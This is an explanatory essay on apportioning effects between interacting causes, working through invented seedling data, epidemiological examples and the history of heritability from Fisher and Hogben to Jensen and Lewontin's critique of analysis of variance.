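# Dividing an effect between interacting causes: from Lewontin's critique of heritability to Shapley feature attribution

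## What it means to divide an effect between causes

Most outcomes have several causes, and people often want to know how much of an outcome each cause is responsible for. Geneticists have asked this about heredity and upbringing, epidemiologists about smoking and asbestos, and courts about two defendants who together injured one person. Machine-learning researchers now ask it about predictive models. *Feature attribution* assigns each input of a model (such as an applicant's income or a word in a sentence) a number meant to express how much that input mattered to the output. The question is easy to answer when the effect of each cause doesn't depend on the others, but hard when causes *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), denied that a single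 result of interacting causes can be divided into shares at all. The best-known feature attribution methods nonetheless compute shares, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation.

### Four seedlings

Suppose a gardener raises seedlings of one variety under four treatments and measures them at the end of the season. (The numbers are invented.)

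| | No extra water | Extra water |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| Fertiliser | 12 cm | 40 cm |

The plot with both fertiliser and water yields 30 cm more than the plot with neither. How much of that 30 cm is due to the fertiliser, and how much to the water?

One method is to add each factor by itself to the bare plot. Fertiliser then adds 2 cm and water adds 10 cm, which leaves 18 cm of the 30 cm effect unassigned. Another method is to start from the full treatment and remove each factor in turn. The seedling loses 20 cm without fertiliser and 28 cm without water, a total of 48 cm, which is 18 cm more than the whole effect. Both experiments are valid and their numbers are correct. They also use the same *baseline* for each factor, meaning the alternative level with which one compares a cause's actual level. For fertiliser, the baseline is "no fertiliser" both times. The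 results for fertiliser differ because water is absent in the first comparison and present in the second.

The 18 that turns up in both failures is the interaction. Write $y_{11}$ for the height with both factors, $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$ for the heights with one, and $y_{00}$ for the height with neither. The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

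$$(y_{11}-y_{00}) - [(y_{10}-y_{00}) + (y_{01}-y_{00})] = y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}$$

The interaction here is 40 − 12 − 20 + 10 = 18 cm. Adding each factor alone leaves the interaction out, so those two effects sum to 30 − 18 = 12 cm. Removing either factor when both are present loses all of it, so those two effects count it twice and sum to 30 + 18 = 48 cm. The interaction is also the change in one factor's effect when the other is present. Fertiliser adds 2 cm to a dry seedling and 20 cm to a watered one, while water adds 10 cm without fertiliser and 28 cm with it. The difference is 18 cm in both cases. This symmetry makes the total effect hard to divide, because nothing about the 18 cm shows whether it belongs to water or fertiliser.

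Adding the factors one at a time gives shares that sum to the total gain, but the shares depend on the order. If fertiliser comes first, it gets 2 and water gets 28; if water comes first, it gets 10 and fertiliser gets 20. A more transparent way to reach the total is to list the interaction separately: 2 for fertiliser, 10 for water and 18 for the two together. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) sets out this decomposition for disease risks. It is exact, but it leaves 60% of the seedling's gain undivided between water and fertiliser.

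Real data can behave the same way. VanderWeele and Knol use data from an earlier study on the risk of lung cancer among smokers and non-smokers, with and without exposure to asbestos. The risk per 10,000 people was 11 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 95 for smokers without it, 67 for non-smokers with it and 450 for smokers with it. People with both exposures therefore had 439 more cases per 10,000 than people with neither. Smoking alone accounts for 84 of these and asbestos alone for 56, a total of 140. If we instead start with both exposures and remove each one separately, we would credit smoking with 383 cases and asbestos with 355, a total of 738, which is more than the 439 there are to divide. Smoking would be responsible for 87% of the excess and asbestos for 81%.

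### When the parts do add up

None of this happens if the outcome function is *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one factor. If the fully treated seedling had grown to 22 cm, a seedling's height would be 10 cm, plus 2 cm if fertilised and 10 cm if watered. Adding or withdrawing a treatment would then change the height by the same amount in any order, and water's share of the 12 cm gain would be 10 cm.

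The classic statement of this condition is from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1859 edition). Mill used "composition of causes" for the principle that applies when the joint effect of several causes is identical to the sum of their separate effects. His model was mechanics, where a body driven north by one force and east by another ends up where it would have been had the forces acted in succession. Chemistry was his contrary case, because water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Mill also remarked in passing that, under composition, the law for each cause acting alone correctly expresses the part *due to that cause* in the joint effect, and this is the point that matters most for dividing effects. The parts exist even if they cancel. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it,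 the level stays the same, but each has still had its full effect.

Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 1994) later used the same Newtonian case to show that "What did this cause contribute?" and "What difference did it make?" are the same question only if Mill's principle holds.

Mill thought that composition was the general rule and its failure the exception, but his own example of the reservoir is not strictly additive. The drain runs more slowly as the water above it falls, so its effect depends on how much the stream has delivered. Mill concedes the slowing in a footnote and sets it aside for simplicity, and he is right that the principle survives. His examples of failed composition are mostly changes of kind, in which a new substance with new properties forms. The seedling is a milder and probably more common failure, in which the effect remains a length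 in centimetres but the lengths do not sum.

Field trials differ on whether the effects of water and fertiliser are additive. *Field and in-silico analysis of harvest index variability in maize silage* reports that the response of maize to added water or nitrogen depends on how scarce the other is. In its simulations, irrigation changed the harvest index (the grain's share of the crop's mass) only above 125 kg of nitrogen per hectare. *Optimizing Water and Nitrogen Management Strategies to Unlock the Production Potential* also reports a statistically significant interaction, in a four-season onion trial in north-western China. *Physiological, canopy, and yield responses of quinoa to irrigation and nitrogen management* reports no significant interaction for grain yield. This is weak evidence for additivity, because the gains from nitrogen were visibly larger under the drier regimes and a test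 can easily miss an interaction of moderate size.

### Centimetres or logarithms

Whether causes interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Seedlings of a different variety reach 10 cm with neither treatment, 20 with fertiliser, 30 with water and 60 with both. In centimetres the interaction is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20. But fertiliser doubles the height whether or not the gardener waters the seedlings, and water triples it with or without fertiliser. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero and the effect can be divided, with log 2 / log 6, or about 39%, going to fertiliser and 61% to water. These shares apply to the sixfold increase in height. They can't be converted into centimetres, because fertiliser adds 10 cm to a dry seedling and 30 cm to a watered one.

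Whether two causes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives the example of a disease with a baseline risk of 4%, which one factor raises to 8% and another to 12%. The effects add if people with both factors have a risk of 16%, and multiply if they have a risk of 24%. Whenever both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales, so reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale conveys little more than that both factors matter. The interaction can even be positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative one. For example, smoking and asbestos together multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 41, which is far more than the sum of their separate effects would give but less than the product of their separate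 ratios (8.6 times 6.1).

Psychologists meet the same problem with quantities that they cannot observe directly. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of two experimental manipulations whose effects on memory strength add. The same manipulations can show an interaction in the rate of recall, because recall does not rise linearly with memory strength.

Changing the scale of measurement can sometimes make the causes add, so that the effect can be divided on the new scale. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the condition from measurement theory: if the lines of the interaction graph do not cross, some transformation that keeps the order of the values will remove the interaction. The original seedlings meet this condition. Replacing the heights 10, 12, 20 and 40 with the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the table additive and gives fertiliser a third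 of the gain. The scores 0, 1, 5 and 6 also keep the order and make the table additive, but they give fertiliser a sixth. Other suitable scores can give it any share between zero and a half. A scale that removes the interaction therefore does not determine the shares unless there is an independent reason to measure on that scale.

Other interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the heights in the same order. Suppose fertiliser still doubled the height of watered seedlings but scorched dry ones, so that they stopped at 8 cm instead of 12. On any such scale, fertiliser would make watered seedlings taller and dry ones shorter. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

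The choice of scale is not arbitrary, because the purpose of the analysis often determines it. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but a doctor with a hundred doses would cure three extra patients in the first group or six in the second, so the doctor should compare the differences.

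### Interaction and mechanism

So far "interaction" has meant a relation between four numbers. In ordinary speech it suggests that two causes physically act on each other, which the arithmetic does not establish. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One gene raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, another raises that of the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither gene, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second and 0.10% with both, so the interaction is 0.04 percentage points. Some people who fall ill with both genes must be people who would have stayed well with either alone, because the three smaller risks add up to only 0.08%. VanderWeele and Knol call this pattern a *mechanistic* interaction and distinguish it from physical contact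 between the causes, which does not occur here.

Some epidemiologists have used "biological interaction" loosely, to mean a mere departure from additivity. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe how the rival meanings of that term and of "synergy" led later commentators to doubt whether anyone should use "biological interaction" at all. In the seedling example, the 18 cm would be the same whether water carries the fertiliser to the roots or the two merely relieve separate shortages.

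### Three requests

Someone who asks "how much is due to the water?" may want to know the water's share of one result, its share of the variation in a population, or the result of an intervention. Much confusion comes from presenting the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

Dividing a single result between its causes means asking, for example, how many of a 40 cm seedling's extra 30 cm the water supplied. Both 10 cm and 28 cm are consistent with the table, and no further fact decides between them. Lewontin thought this request was absurd whenever causes interact. It would be like using the volumes of brick and mortar to compare how much a bricklayer and his mate each contributed to a wall. Feature attribution for a single prediction looks very much like this request.

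A cause's share of variation is defined only for a population. Variation is usually measured by the *variance*, the average squared distance of the individual values from their mean. In a field where every plot gets fertiliser and half get water, the heights are 12 and 40, the variance is 196, and all of it comes from differences in water. In a second field, where every plot gets water and half get fertiliser, the heights are 20 and 40, the variance is 100, and all of it comes from differences in fertiliser. The plant biology is the same in both fields, and a 40 cm seedling given both water and fertiliser could stand in either.

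In a mixed field, statisticians start from the *main effect* of each factor, which is its effect averaged over the levels of the other. With half the plots watered and, independently, half fertilised, the main effect of fertiliser is the average of 2 and 20, which is 11, and that of water is the average of 10 and 28, which is 19. These sum to 30, but the averages depend on how many plots get each treatment. If the gardener waters nine plots in ten and still fertilises half, fertiliser's main effect rises to 18.2 and the sum to 37.2. The main effects sum to 30 only when the watered fraction and the fertilised fraction add up to one.

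The easiest question to answer is what an intervention would do. The fully treated seedling reaches 40 cm, but it would reach only 12 cm without water and 20 cm without fertiliser. The two losses need not add up to any particular total, because they are the effects of two different actions. The smoking and asbestos figures can be used in the same way. If they reflect causal effects, keeping asbestos away from 10,000 smokers prevents 355 cancers, while keeping it away from 10,000 non-smokers prevents 56, so the smokers' homes should come first.

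Lewontin mainly objected to people treating a share of variation as a prediction of what an intervention would do. He was criticising the use of *heritability*, the share of a trait's variance in a population that geneticists assign to genetic variation. He pointed out that a simple change of environment could transform a trait even if its heritability was 1. In the first field, for example, fertiliser accounts for none of the variation because every plot has it, but removing it would halve the height of every watered seedling.

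The word "local" causes confusion in this literature because it has three meanings. Lewontin called the analysis of variance local because its result holds only for the mix of genotypes and environments in the population sampled. Sober meant nearly the opposite: he called a question local if it can be answered from facts about the single case, regardless of the population. In machine learning, a local explanation concerns a single prediction. Clearer terms are *population-bound* for Lewontin's sense, *intrinsic* for Sober's, and "about one prediction" for the machine-learning sense. A number about one prediction can still be population-bound if the method compares that prediction with the average over some set of other inputs.

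## Analysis of variance and the nature–nurture question, 1918 to 1969

Every person's height depends on both genes and food, so it makes little sense to ask how many of one person's centimetres came from genes. But it can make sense to ask why one person is taller than another. Two brothers raised on the same diet may differ only because of their genes, although neither would have grown without food. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who proposed the distinction between nature and nurture, also proposed studying twins to separate the two. By the 1910s his followers, known as biometricians, could use correlation coefficients to describe how closely relatives resemble each other, but they had no measure of variation that they could divide between causes.

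### Fisher and Wright

The statistician Ronald Fisher provided that measure in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918), which gave the name "variance" to the square of the standard deviation. Suppose one cause alone would give a population's heights a standard deviation of 3 cm, and another alone would give 4 cm. If the causes are independent, their variances add (9 + 16 = 25), so together they give a standard deviation of 5 cm rather than 7. The first cause contributes 36% of the variance and the second 64%. In the same passage, Fisher warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation" because it obscures the distinction between the individual and the population.

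The variances add only if the causes occur independently and their effects add. Causes occur independently when people exposed to one are no more likely than others to be exposed to the other. If a gardener waters half the plots and independently chooses half to fertilise, the causes are independent but their effects do not add.

Fisher applied his method to human stature. The heights of brothers had a correlation of 0.54, and he concluded from this that ancestry accounted for 54% of the variance. He explained the other 46% by the different genes that brothers inherit from the same parents, and thought it very unlikely that causes other than heredity accounted for as much as 5%. But brothers usually also share a home, and his calculation includes any resemblance due to the home in the share for ancestry. Fisher relied here on earlier studies by Galton and the biometrician Karl Pearson, which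 had found that measurable features of the environment had much less effect on stature than heredity did.

Fisher already had to deal with interaction in his paper, though between genes. People carry two copies of most genes, and the effect of one copy can depend on the other (*dominance*) or on different genes (*epistasis*). For each gene, Fisher found the straight line that best fit the values of the three possible genotypes. The line gives the additive part of the gene's effect, which makes relatives resemble each other. He treated departures from the line much like measurement errors.

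The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed a similar division by a different method in 1920. He drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a *path coefficient*, which is the standard deviation the effect would have if only that cause varied, divided by its actual standard deviation. If the causes are independent and additive, the squares of the coefficients sum to one and can serve as shares of the variance. Wright used them to study the white patches on guinea pigs. Heredity accounted for about 42% of the variance in a randomly bred stock, but only about 3% in a line inbred for many generations. The genes for coat pattern worked the same way in both groups, but they hardly varied among the inbred animals.

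Wright's definition is ambiguous if the causes interact. Suppose that when only fertiliser varies between seedlings, the standard deviation of their heights is 1 cm if they are all dry and 10 cm if they are all watered. The phrase "if only that cause varied" doesn't specify which standard deviation to use.

### Twelve varieties of potato

In 1919 Fisher moved to the Rothamsted agricultural station, where he could no longer treat the environment as negligible because his job was to measure its effects on crops. When two trials of the same manures disagreed, agronomists there often supposed that the varieties in the trials responded differently, which would be an interaction between variety and manure. Fisher and Mackenzie (1923), in *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, suspected that many of these disagreements came from ordinary experimental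 error, which people tended to underestimate.

Fisher and Mackenzie tested this on a field of 0.162 acres, half of which received farmyard manure. Each half contained three plots of each of twelve potato varieties, and each plot had three rows: one with sulphate of potash, one with chloride of potash and one with neither. This gave 72 combinations of variety and treatment. They divided the variation in yield into parts for variety, for manuring, for "deviations from summation formula" and for differences between parallel plots. The third part is the interaction, the variation not accounted for by adding the average effects of variety and treatment. It was no larger than chance could plausibly explain, and Fisher concluded that the varieties did not differ in their response. He used the same result in his influential textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925).

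The trial also compared the sum with a product. Eden, of the Tea Research Institute of Ceylon, later cited it as showing that a sum describes the joint effect of variety and manure poorly and that a product fits better. This is plausible, since a poor variety is unlikely to gain as many kilograms from manure as a good one. The lack of a significant departure from the sum did not establish that the effects were additive, because a small trial couldn't distinguish the departures from noise.

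### The seedlings as an analysis of variance

The procedure that Fisher developed at Rothamsted is the *analysis of variance*, or ANOVA. For two factors it writes each result as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is the average deviation from it at level $i$ of the first factor, and $b_j$ is the average deviation at level $j$ of the second. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Real data also require an error term for differences between plots that received the same treatment. If the factors occur independently, the variances of the separate terms sum to the total variance.

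Suppose the four treatments of the seedlings are equally common. The mean height is 20.5 cm. Fertilised seedlings average 26 cm and unfertilised ones 15 cm, which is 5.5 cm either side of the mean. Watered seedlings average 30 cm and dry ones 11 cm, which is 9.5 cm either side. Adding these deviations predicts 35.5 cm for the fully treated seedling, which is actually 40 cm tall, so the interaction term is 4.5 cm. It has the same size, with a plus or minus sign, in the other three cells. Squaring the deviations gives the variances:

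| Source | Deviation from the mean | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | ±5.5 cm | 30.25 | 21.5% |
| Water | ±9.5 cm | 90.25 | 64.1% |
| Interaction | ±4.5 cm | 20.25 | 14.4% |
| Total | | 140.75 | 100% |

The interaction was 18 of the 30 cm that the two treatments together add, or 60%, but it is only 14.4% of the variance. Part of the reason is that each main effect is an average that includes half of the 18 cm, and the interaction term measures only how far the effects in each cell depart from these averages. Squaring then makes the smaller deviations count for even less. Fertiliser's effect varies tenfold in this table, so a small interaction share doesn't mean that one factor has nearly the same effect at every level of the other.

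### Heritability and what breeders do with it

Geneticists apply the same division to a trait such as height, with genotypes and environments as the factors. If $V_P$ is the variance of the trait, then

$$V_P = V_G + V_E + V_{G\times E} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,E)$$

where $V_G$ is the variance due to genetic differences, $V_E$ the variance due to environmental differences and $V_{G\times E}$ the variance due to their interaction. The covariance term appears when some genotypes occur more often in some environments, as when a farmer gives the best cows the best feed. Genetic variance divides further into an additive part $V_A$, a part due to dominance $V_D$ and a part due to epistasis $V_I$. Heritability has two common definitions:

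$$H^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P} \quad \text{(broad-sense)} \qquad\qquad h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P} \quad \text{(narrow-sense)}$$

If the two rows of the seedling table were two varieties instead of two fertiliser treatments, the broad-sense heritability of height would be 30.25/140.75, or about 0.21.

The additive part depends on how common each version of a gene is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the example of a plant that is 1 unit high with two copies of gene version *a*, but 2 units high with either one or two copies of version *A*. If the plants mate randomly and both versions are equally common, two thirds of the genetic variance is additive and one third is due to dominance. If 90% of the copies are *A*, the additive part falls to 18%, even though the gene affects a given plant in the same way. Most plants then have at least one copy of *A*, so another copy rarely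 changes the height.

Narrow-sense heritability is useful to breeders because parents pass on single copies of genes, while the combinations that produce dominance break up in each generation. If a breeder selects parents that exceed the population average by $S$, their offspring should exceed it by

$$R = h^2 S$$

Suppose plants average 50 cm and a breeder breeds only from a group that averages 60 cm. With a narrow-sense heritability of 0.4, the next generation should average 54 cm. This is a legitimate prediction from a share of variance, and breeders can check it within a generation. But it covers only the effect of choosing different parents while conditions stay much the same, not the effect of a new fertiliser.

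### Hogben's flies

Lancelot Hogben, a British experimental biologist and socialist, had recently taken a chair in London for which Fisher, a committed eugenicist, had also applied. In February 1933 Hogben wrote to ask Fisher whether attributing 90% of a variance to heredity meant that the variance would fall by 10% if everyone had the same environment, or by 90% if everyone had the same genes. Fisher replied the next day that the two statements were equivalent as long as heredity and environment were not correlated.

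Hogben answered that correlation was not his concern. He sent Fisher some figures from Joseph Krafka's experiments of 1920 on two strains of fruit fly with abnormally narrow eyes. Krafka had raised the flies at different temperatures and counted the facets in their eyes:

| | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bar strain | 189 | 74 |
| Ultra-bar strain | 52 | 25 |

With all four groups equally common, strain and temperature are uncorrelated and the variance is 3,906.5. An analysis of variance assigns 55% of this to strain, 32% to temperature and 12% to interaction. By Fisher's first answer, raising every fly at the same temperature should reduce the variance by temperature's share. Hogben pointed out that the result depends on the temperature chosen. At 25 °C the variance falls to 600, a reduction of 85%. At 15 °C it rises to 4,692, because the strains differ more in the cold. Removing the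 genetic differences has the same problem, since the variance is 3,306 if all the flies are low-bar and 182 if all are ultra-bar.

Fisher now saw that Hogben was asking about what he called "non-linear interaction". He replied that such cases were exceptional and that many of them disappeared when the trait was measured on a better scale. Facet number, for example, became nearly additive when expressed in logarithms. He also told Hogben that he was "under no obligation to analyse variance into parts" if the parts could not be easily separated.

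Fisher was right about the logarithms. Raising the temperature from 15 to 25 °C divides the facet number by 2.6 in one strain and 2.1 in the other, and on a logarithmic scale the interaction falls from 12% of the variance to about 0.5%. On that scale, raising all the flies at either temperature reduces the variance, by 21% at 15 °C and 44% at 25 °C, while temperature's share of the variance is 33%. This improvement applies to proportional differences, so someone who wants to know how many facets the flies will have must still use Hogben's original numbers.

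In another of Hogben's examples, flies of one mutant strain develop deformed abdomens in moist cultures but look normal in dry ones. The variation due to the mutation disappears if the laboratory keeps every bottle dry and increases if it keeps every bottle moist. No change of scale can make the effects of the mutation and moisture additive, because mutant and normal flies that score the same in dry bottles will do so on any scale, while those in moist bottles will still differ.

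Hogben published the argument later that year in *Nature and Nurture*, where he plotted Krafka's results as curves of facet number against temperature. Such a curve, now called a *norm of reaction*, shows the phenotype (the observable trait) that a genotype produces in each environment. Hogben argued that when two groups differ in both strain and temperature, the question of how much of the difference in facet number is due to heredity has no definite meaning. He had raised the same difficulty as dividing the seedling's 30 cm, four decades before Lewontin's paper. He also had a political aim, which was to counter people who used Fisher's 5% to argue that fairer access to medical care could do little for the population and that improvement would have to come from selective breeding.

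Fisher replied again in a 1935 letter to the geneticist J. A. Fraser Roberts. He wrote that geneticists counted as genetic only what fitted an additive formula, so any interaction went to the non-genetic side and made heredity look *less* important than it was. He was partly correct, since the 14.4% for interaction in the seedling table isn't credited to either main effect. But the main effects also contain interaction. The main effect of strain in Krafka's data, 93 facets, is the average of 137 at 15 °C and 49 at 25 °C. Fisher also did not answer Hogben's question in the letter, which was whether the shares predict what happens when the environment changes. Crediting heredity with a larger share would not make the shares predict this.

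Fisher wanted to measure the relative importance of causes, so he treated interaction as a complication to test for and, if possible, remove by rescaling. Hogben, whose training in experimental embryology shaped his view, took interaction to be a fact about how organisms develop, worth studying for its own sake. Both can accept the same analysis of variance for Krafka's flies. The interaction term measures how much the strains' responses to temperature differ, and an embryologist can then ask why.

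### Haldane's count

Fisher thought interactions were of possible but unproved importance. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane approached the matter in 1946 by counting the patterns that nature could produce. If $m$ genotypes each grow in $n$ environments, there are $mn$ results to rank from best to worst. Ignoring which genotype and which environment comes first in the list, the number of possible rankings is

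$$\frac{(mn)!}{m!\,n!}$$

Two genotypes in two environments give six rankings. In two of them, one genotype is better in both environments and one environment is better for both genotypes. In the other four, the better genotype depends on the environment, the better environment depends on the genotype, or both. No order-preserving change of scale can make those four additive, so Fisher's remedy can work only for the first two. Ten genotypes in ten environments give about $7 \times 10^{144}$ rankings.

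The count shows that additivity is a strong assumption that requires evidence, and that a single heritability value cannot describe how a set of genotypes responds to different environments. It doesn't show that reversals are common, because the rankings need not be equally likely; good soil, for example, is good for most crops.

### Jensen's inference

The dispute became a public controversy in 1969, when the American educational psychologist Arthur Jensen published "How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?" in the *Harvard Educational Review*. Jensen began by claiming that compensatory education for disadvantaged children had failed. He used studies of twins and other relatives to estimate the heritability of IQ at about 0.8. He inferred that most differences in IQ between individuals were genetic and that ordinary improvements in the environment would raise IQ only a little.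 He also argued that genetic differences were a reasonable hypothesis for part of the gap in average IQ between black and white Americans.

The estimate itself was open to question. Some of the twin data came from the psychologist Cyril Burt, whose figures later proved unreliable. Twin studies also have trouble detecting interaction. A common shortcut estimates heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with correlations of 0.95 and 0.55 for height, which give 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. If some genotypes benefit more than others from a good home, identical twins raised together share this benefit completely, because they share both the genotype and the home, while fraternal twins share it only in part. The formula then counts the interaction as genetic, the opposite of the bias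 Fisher described to Roberts.

Even if 0.8 is correct, the small share of variance due to *existing* environmental differences does not imply that *changing* the environment, through education for example, must have a small effect. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points and so a variance of 225. If the environment accounts for 20% of this, or 45, its effects have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Moving a child from an environment two standard deviations below average to one two standard deviations above it would then raise the child's IQ by 27 points, even if genes and environment do not interact. That figure is generous, because some of the 20% consists of accidents and measurement error that no school could change. But an intervention might also create conditions that nobody in the sample had experienced, and the sample's variance contains no information about their effects.

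Interaction makes the step even less secure. In the seedling table, fertiliser accounts for 21.5% of the variance, about the same as the environment's share in Jensen's estimate, yet it doubles the height of watered seedlings.

Jensen knew that heritability describes a population rather than a person, and he accepted that heritability within groups does not prove that the difference between them is genetic, but he thought it made a genetic explanation more plausible. By the arithmetic above, an environmental explanation of a 15-point gap would need the groups' average environments to differ by 2.2 standard deviations, which seemed too much. This calculation assumes that whatever separates the groups also varies within them. If a gardener waters one whole field and leaves another dry, then fertilises half of each, fertiliser accounts for all the variance within each field. The plants average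 30 cm in the watered field and 11 cm in the dry one, and the difference is entirely due to water. Jensen answered that nobody had identified an environmental factor that worked like this for IQ, but heritability can't settle whether one exists.

Lewontin replied to Jensen in 1970 and extended his criticism to the analysis of variance itself in 1974. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) places both papers in his wider campaign against the view that genes determine most differences between people.

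## Lewontin's argument against apportioning, 1974 to the present

Lewontin wrote his 1974 paper in response to two articles by the geneticist Newton Morton and his colleagues in the same issue of the *American Journal of Human Genetics*. Morton had warned against treating heritability as a measure of how well a medical treatment or a change of environment would work. Lewontin agreed, but he blamed the confusion on linear models that divide variation between causes, which Morton's own articles relied on.

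### Alternative causes and joint causes

Lewontin began with cases in which it makes sense to ask which cause was responsible. Some people have a disorder because they carry two copies of a rare defective gene. Others have the same disorder because many common genes of small effect combined with an unfavourable environment. These causes are *alternatives*, since either can produce the disorder without the other. Telling them apart is useful because the risk to the patient's future children differs, and the best treatment may too.

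Most traits have causes that interact to produce a single result. Everyone's height, for example, comes from genes working in a particular sequence of environments. Lewontin thought the nature–nurture dispute arose because people treated such joint causes as alternatives. He saw the same confusion in the term "phenocopy", which geneticists use for an individual whose environment has made it resemble a mutant. Both the mutant and the phenocopy needed genes and an environment, but the term implies that genes caused the mutant and the environment caused the phenocopy.

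Lewontin illustrated the difference with a wall. If two men lay the bricks, they can fairly compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, they can't tell who contributed more by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick. He thought it even more absurd to ask what proportions of a plant's height are due to fertiliser and to water, or how many inches of a man's height are due to his genes.

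These examples combine two difficulties. One is that both causes are necessary, which can prevent a division even when their effects add. In the additive version of the seedling table, where the fully treated plant reaches 22 cm, the 12 cm gain can be divided between fertiliser and water. But the other 10 cm can't be divided among seed, soil and light, because removing any one of them would leave no plant. Additivity allows us to divide a difference from a baseline, but not the whole height. A man's height has no such baseline, because a person could not grow to any height without genes.

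The other difficulty is statistical interaction, which prevents us from dividing even the difference. When the fully treated seedling reaches 40 cm, fertiliser's share of the 30 cm gain can be 2 cm or 20 cm.

In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) distinguishes two senses of "interaction". In the loose sense, genes and environment interact whenever both contribute to a trait, which nobody now disputes. In the strict sense, they interact only if their effects do not add. Evidence that every trait needs both genes and an environment is therefore not evidence of interaction in the strict sense. The philosopher Neven Sesardic, who has defended heritability against Lewontin since 1993, also starts from "two concepts of interaction" in *A tangle of interactions*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Making Sense of Heritability*.

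### Two separate claims

Lewontin made one claim about single cases and another about variance. The first is that when causes interact, nobody can divide a single result into a share for each cause. He supported it with little more than the examples above. The seedling's 30 cm gain is a better argument for it because the gain has no unique division.

The variance claim, which takes up most of the paper, is that the shares from an analysis of variance hold only for one mix of genotypes and environments and do not show what an intervention would do. It is independent of the single-case claim, since someone could accept that one person's height cannot be divided into genetic and environmental shares and still consider heritability a useful fact about a population. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes the single-case claim as widely accepted for genes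 and environment, so the dispute since 1974 has mostly been about variance.

### From the plant to its deviation from the mean

Geneticists could not divide an individual's height between its causes, so they used the analysis of variance to divide the height's deviation from the population mean. Lewontin objected that they had replaced what they wanted to explain with something else, "almost without noticing it".

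He had two complaints about the new quantity. The first was that the equation is a tautology, since the interaction and error terms consist of whatever the other terms leave over, so the two sides must balance. The second was that every term is in units of the phenotype, such as centimetres of height, and none is in units of the environment, such as litres of water or degrees of temperature. Anyone planning to change the environment needs to know how the plants respond to it, but a small environment term could mean either that they did not respond to large differences or that the environments hardly differed.

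His other complaint was that each term depends on the rest of the population. Take a seedling that has had both treatments and stands 40 cm tall, in three fields where half the plots get fertiliser but the proportion with extra water differs:

| Plots watered | Mean height | Fertiliser term | Water term | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.9 cm | +1.9 cm | +17.1 cm | +8.1 cm |
| 50% | 20.5 cm | +5.5 cm | +9.5 cm | +4.5 cm |
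| 90% | 28.1 cm | +9.1 cm | +1.9 cm | +0.9 cm |

In each row the mean and the three terms sum to 40 cm. The seedling and its treatment are the same in all three fields, yet fertiliser's term rises from 1.9 to 9.1 cm because the gardener has watered more of the other plots. The terms correctly describe how the seedling compares with its neighbours, but they do not show how fertiliser and water made it grow.

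### What the norm of reaction adds

Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction itself, as Hogben had urged in 1933. He drew eight hypothetical pairs of curves to show how an analysis of variance can misrepresent them.

In one pair of genotypes, the phenotype rises with temperature for both, but the lines cross, so one genotype is better in the cold and the other in the heat. The two are equally good on average over all temperatures. If a population lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance will assign a large share to genotype and very little to interaction, although over the whole range the genotype share is very small and the interaction share is large. In another pair, the phenotype rises to a peak and then falls as temperature increases, as the activity of many enzymes does, and the two genotypes peak at different temperatures. A population living entirely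 on one side of the point where the curves cross will show large effects of genotype and environment and almost no interaction.

A third drawing shows *canalisation*, where development is stable across the environments a species usually lives in. Neither genes nor environment makes much difference within that range, but both do outside it. Variance measured under historically common conditions would therefore not show how much people might differ under new ones.

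Lewontin concluded that an analysis of variance is too specific, because its result holds for one population at one time, and too general, because very different causal processes can produce the same shares. He gave the example of a gene that affects skin colour. If employers in a society discriminate against people with dark skin, the gene lowers income there, and the difference will appear in an analysis of variance as heritability of "economic success". A law against discrimination could remove the difference without changing anyone's DNA.

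### How the shares change with the field

The three fields in the previous table have the following variances:

| Plots watered | Total variance | Fertiliser | Water | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.4 | 8.3% | 74.9% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 140.8 | 21.5% | 64.1% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 122.6 | 67.6% | 26.5% | 5.9% |

Water has the larger share in the first two fields and fertiliser in the third. If the two fertiliser treatments were two varieties, the broad-sense heritability of height would range from 0.08 to 0.68 with no change in either variety.

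The shares are also a poor guide to action. In the third field, water's share is only about a quarter, but a fertilised seedling would be 28 cm shorter without water.

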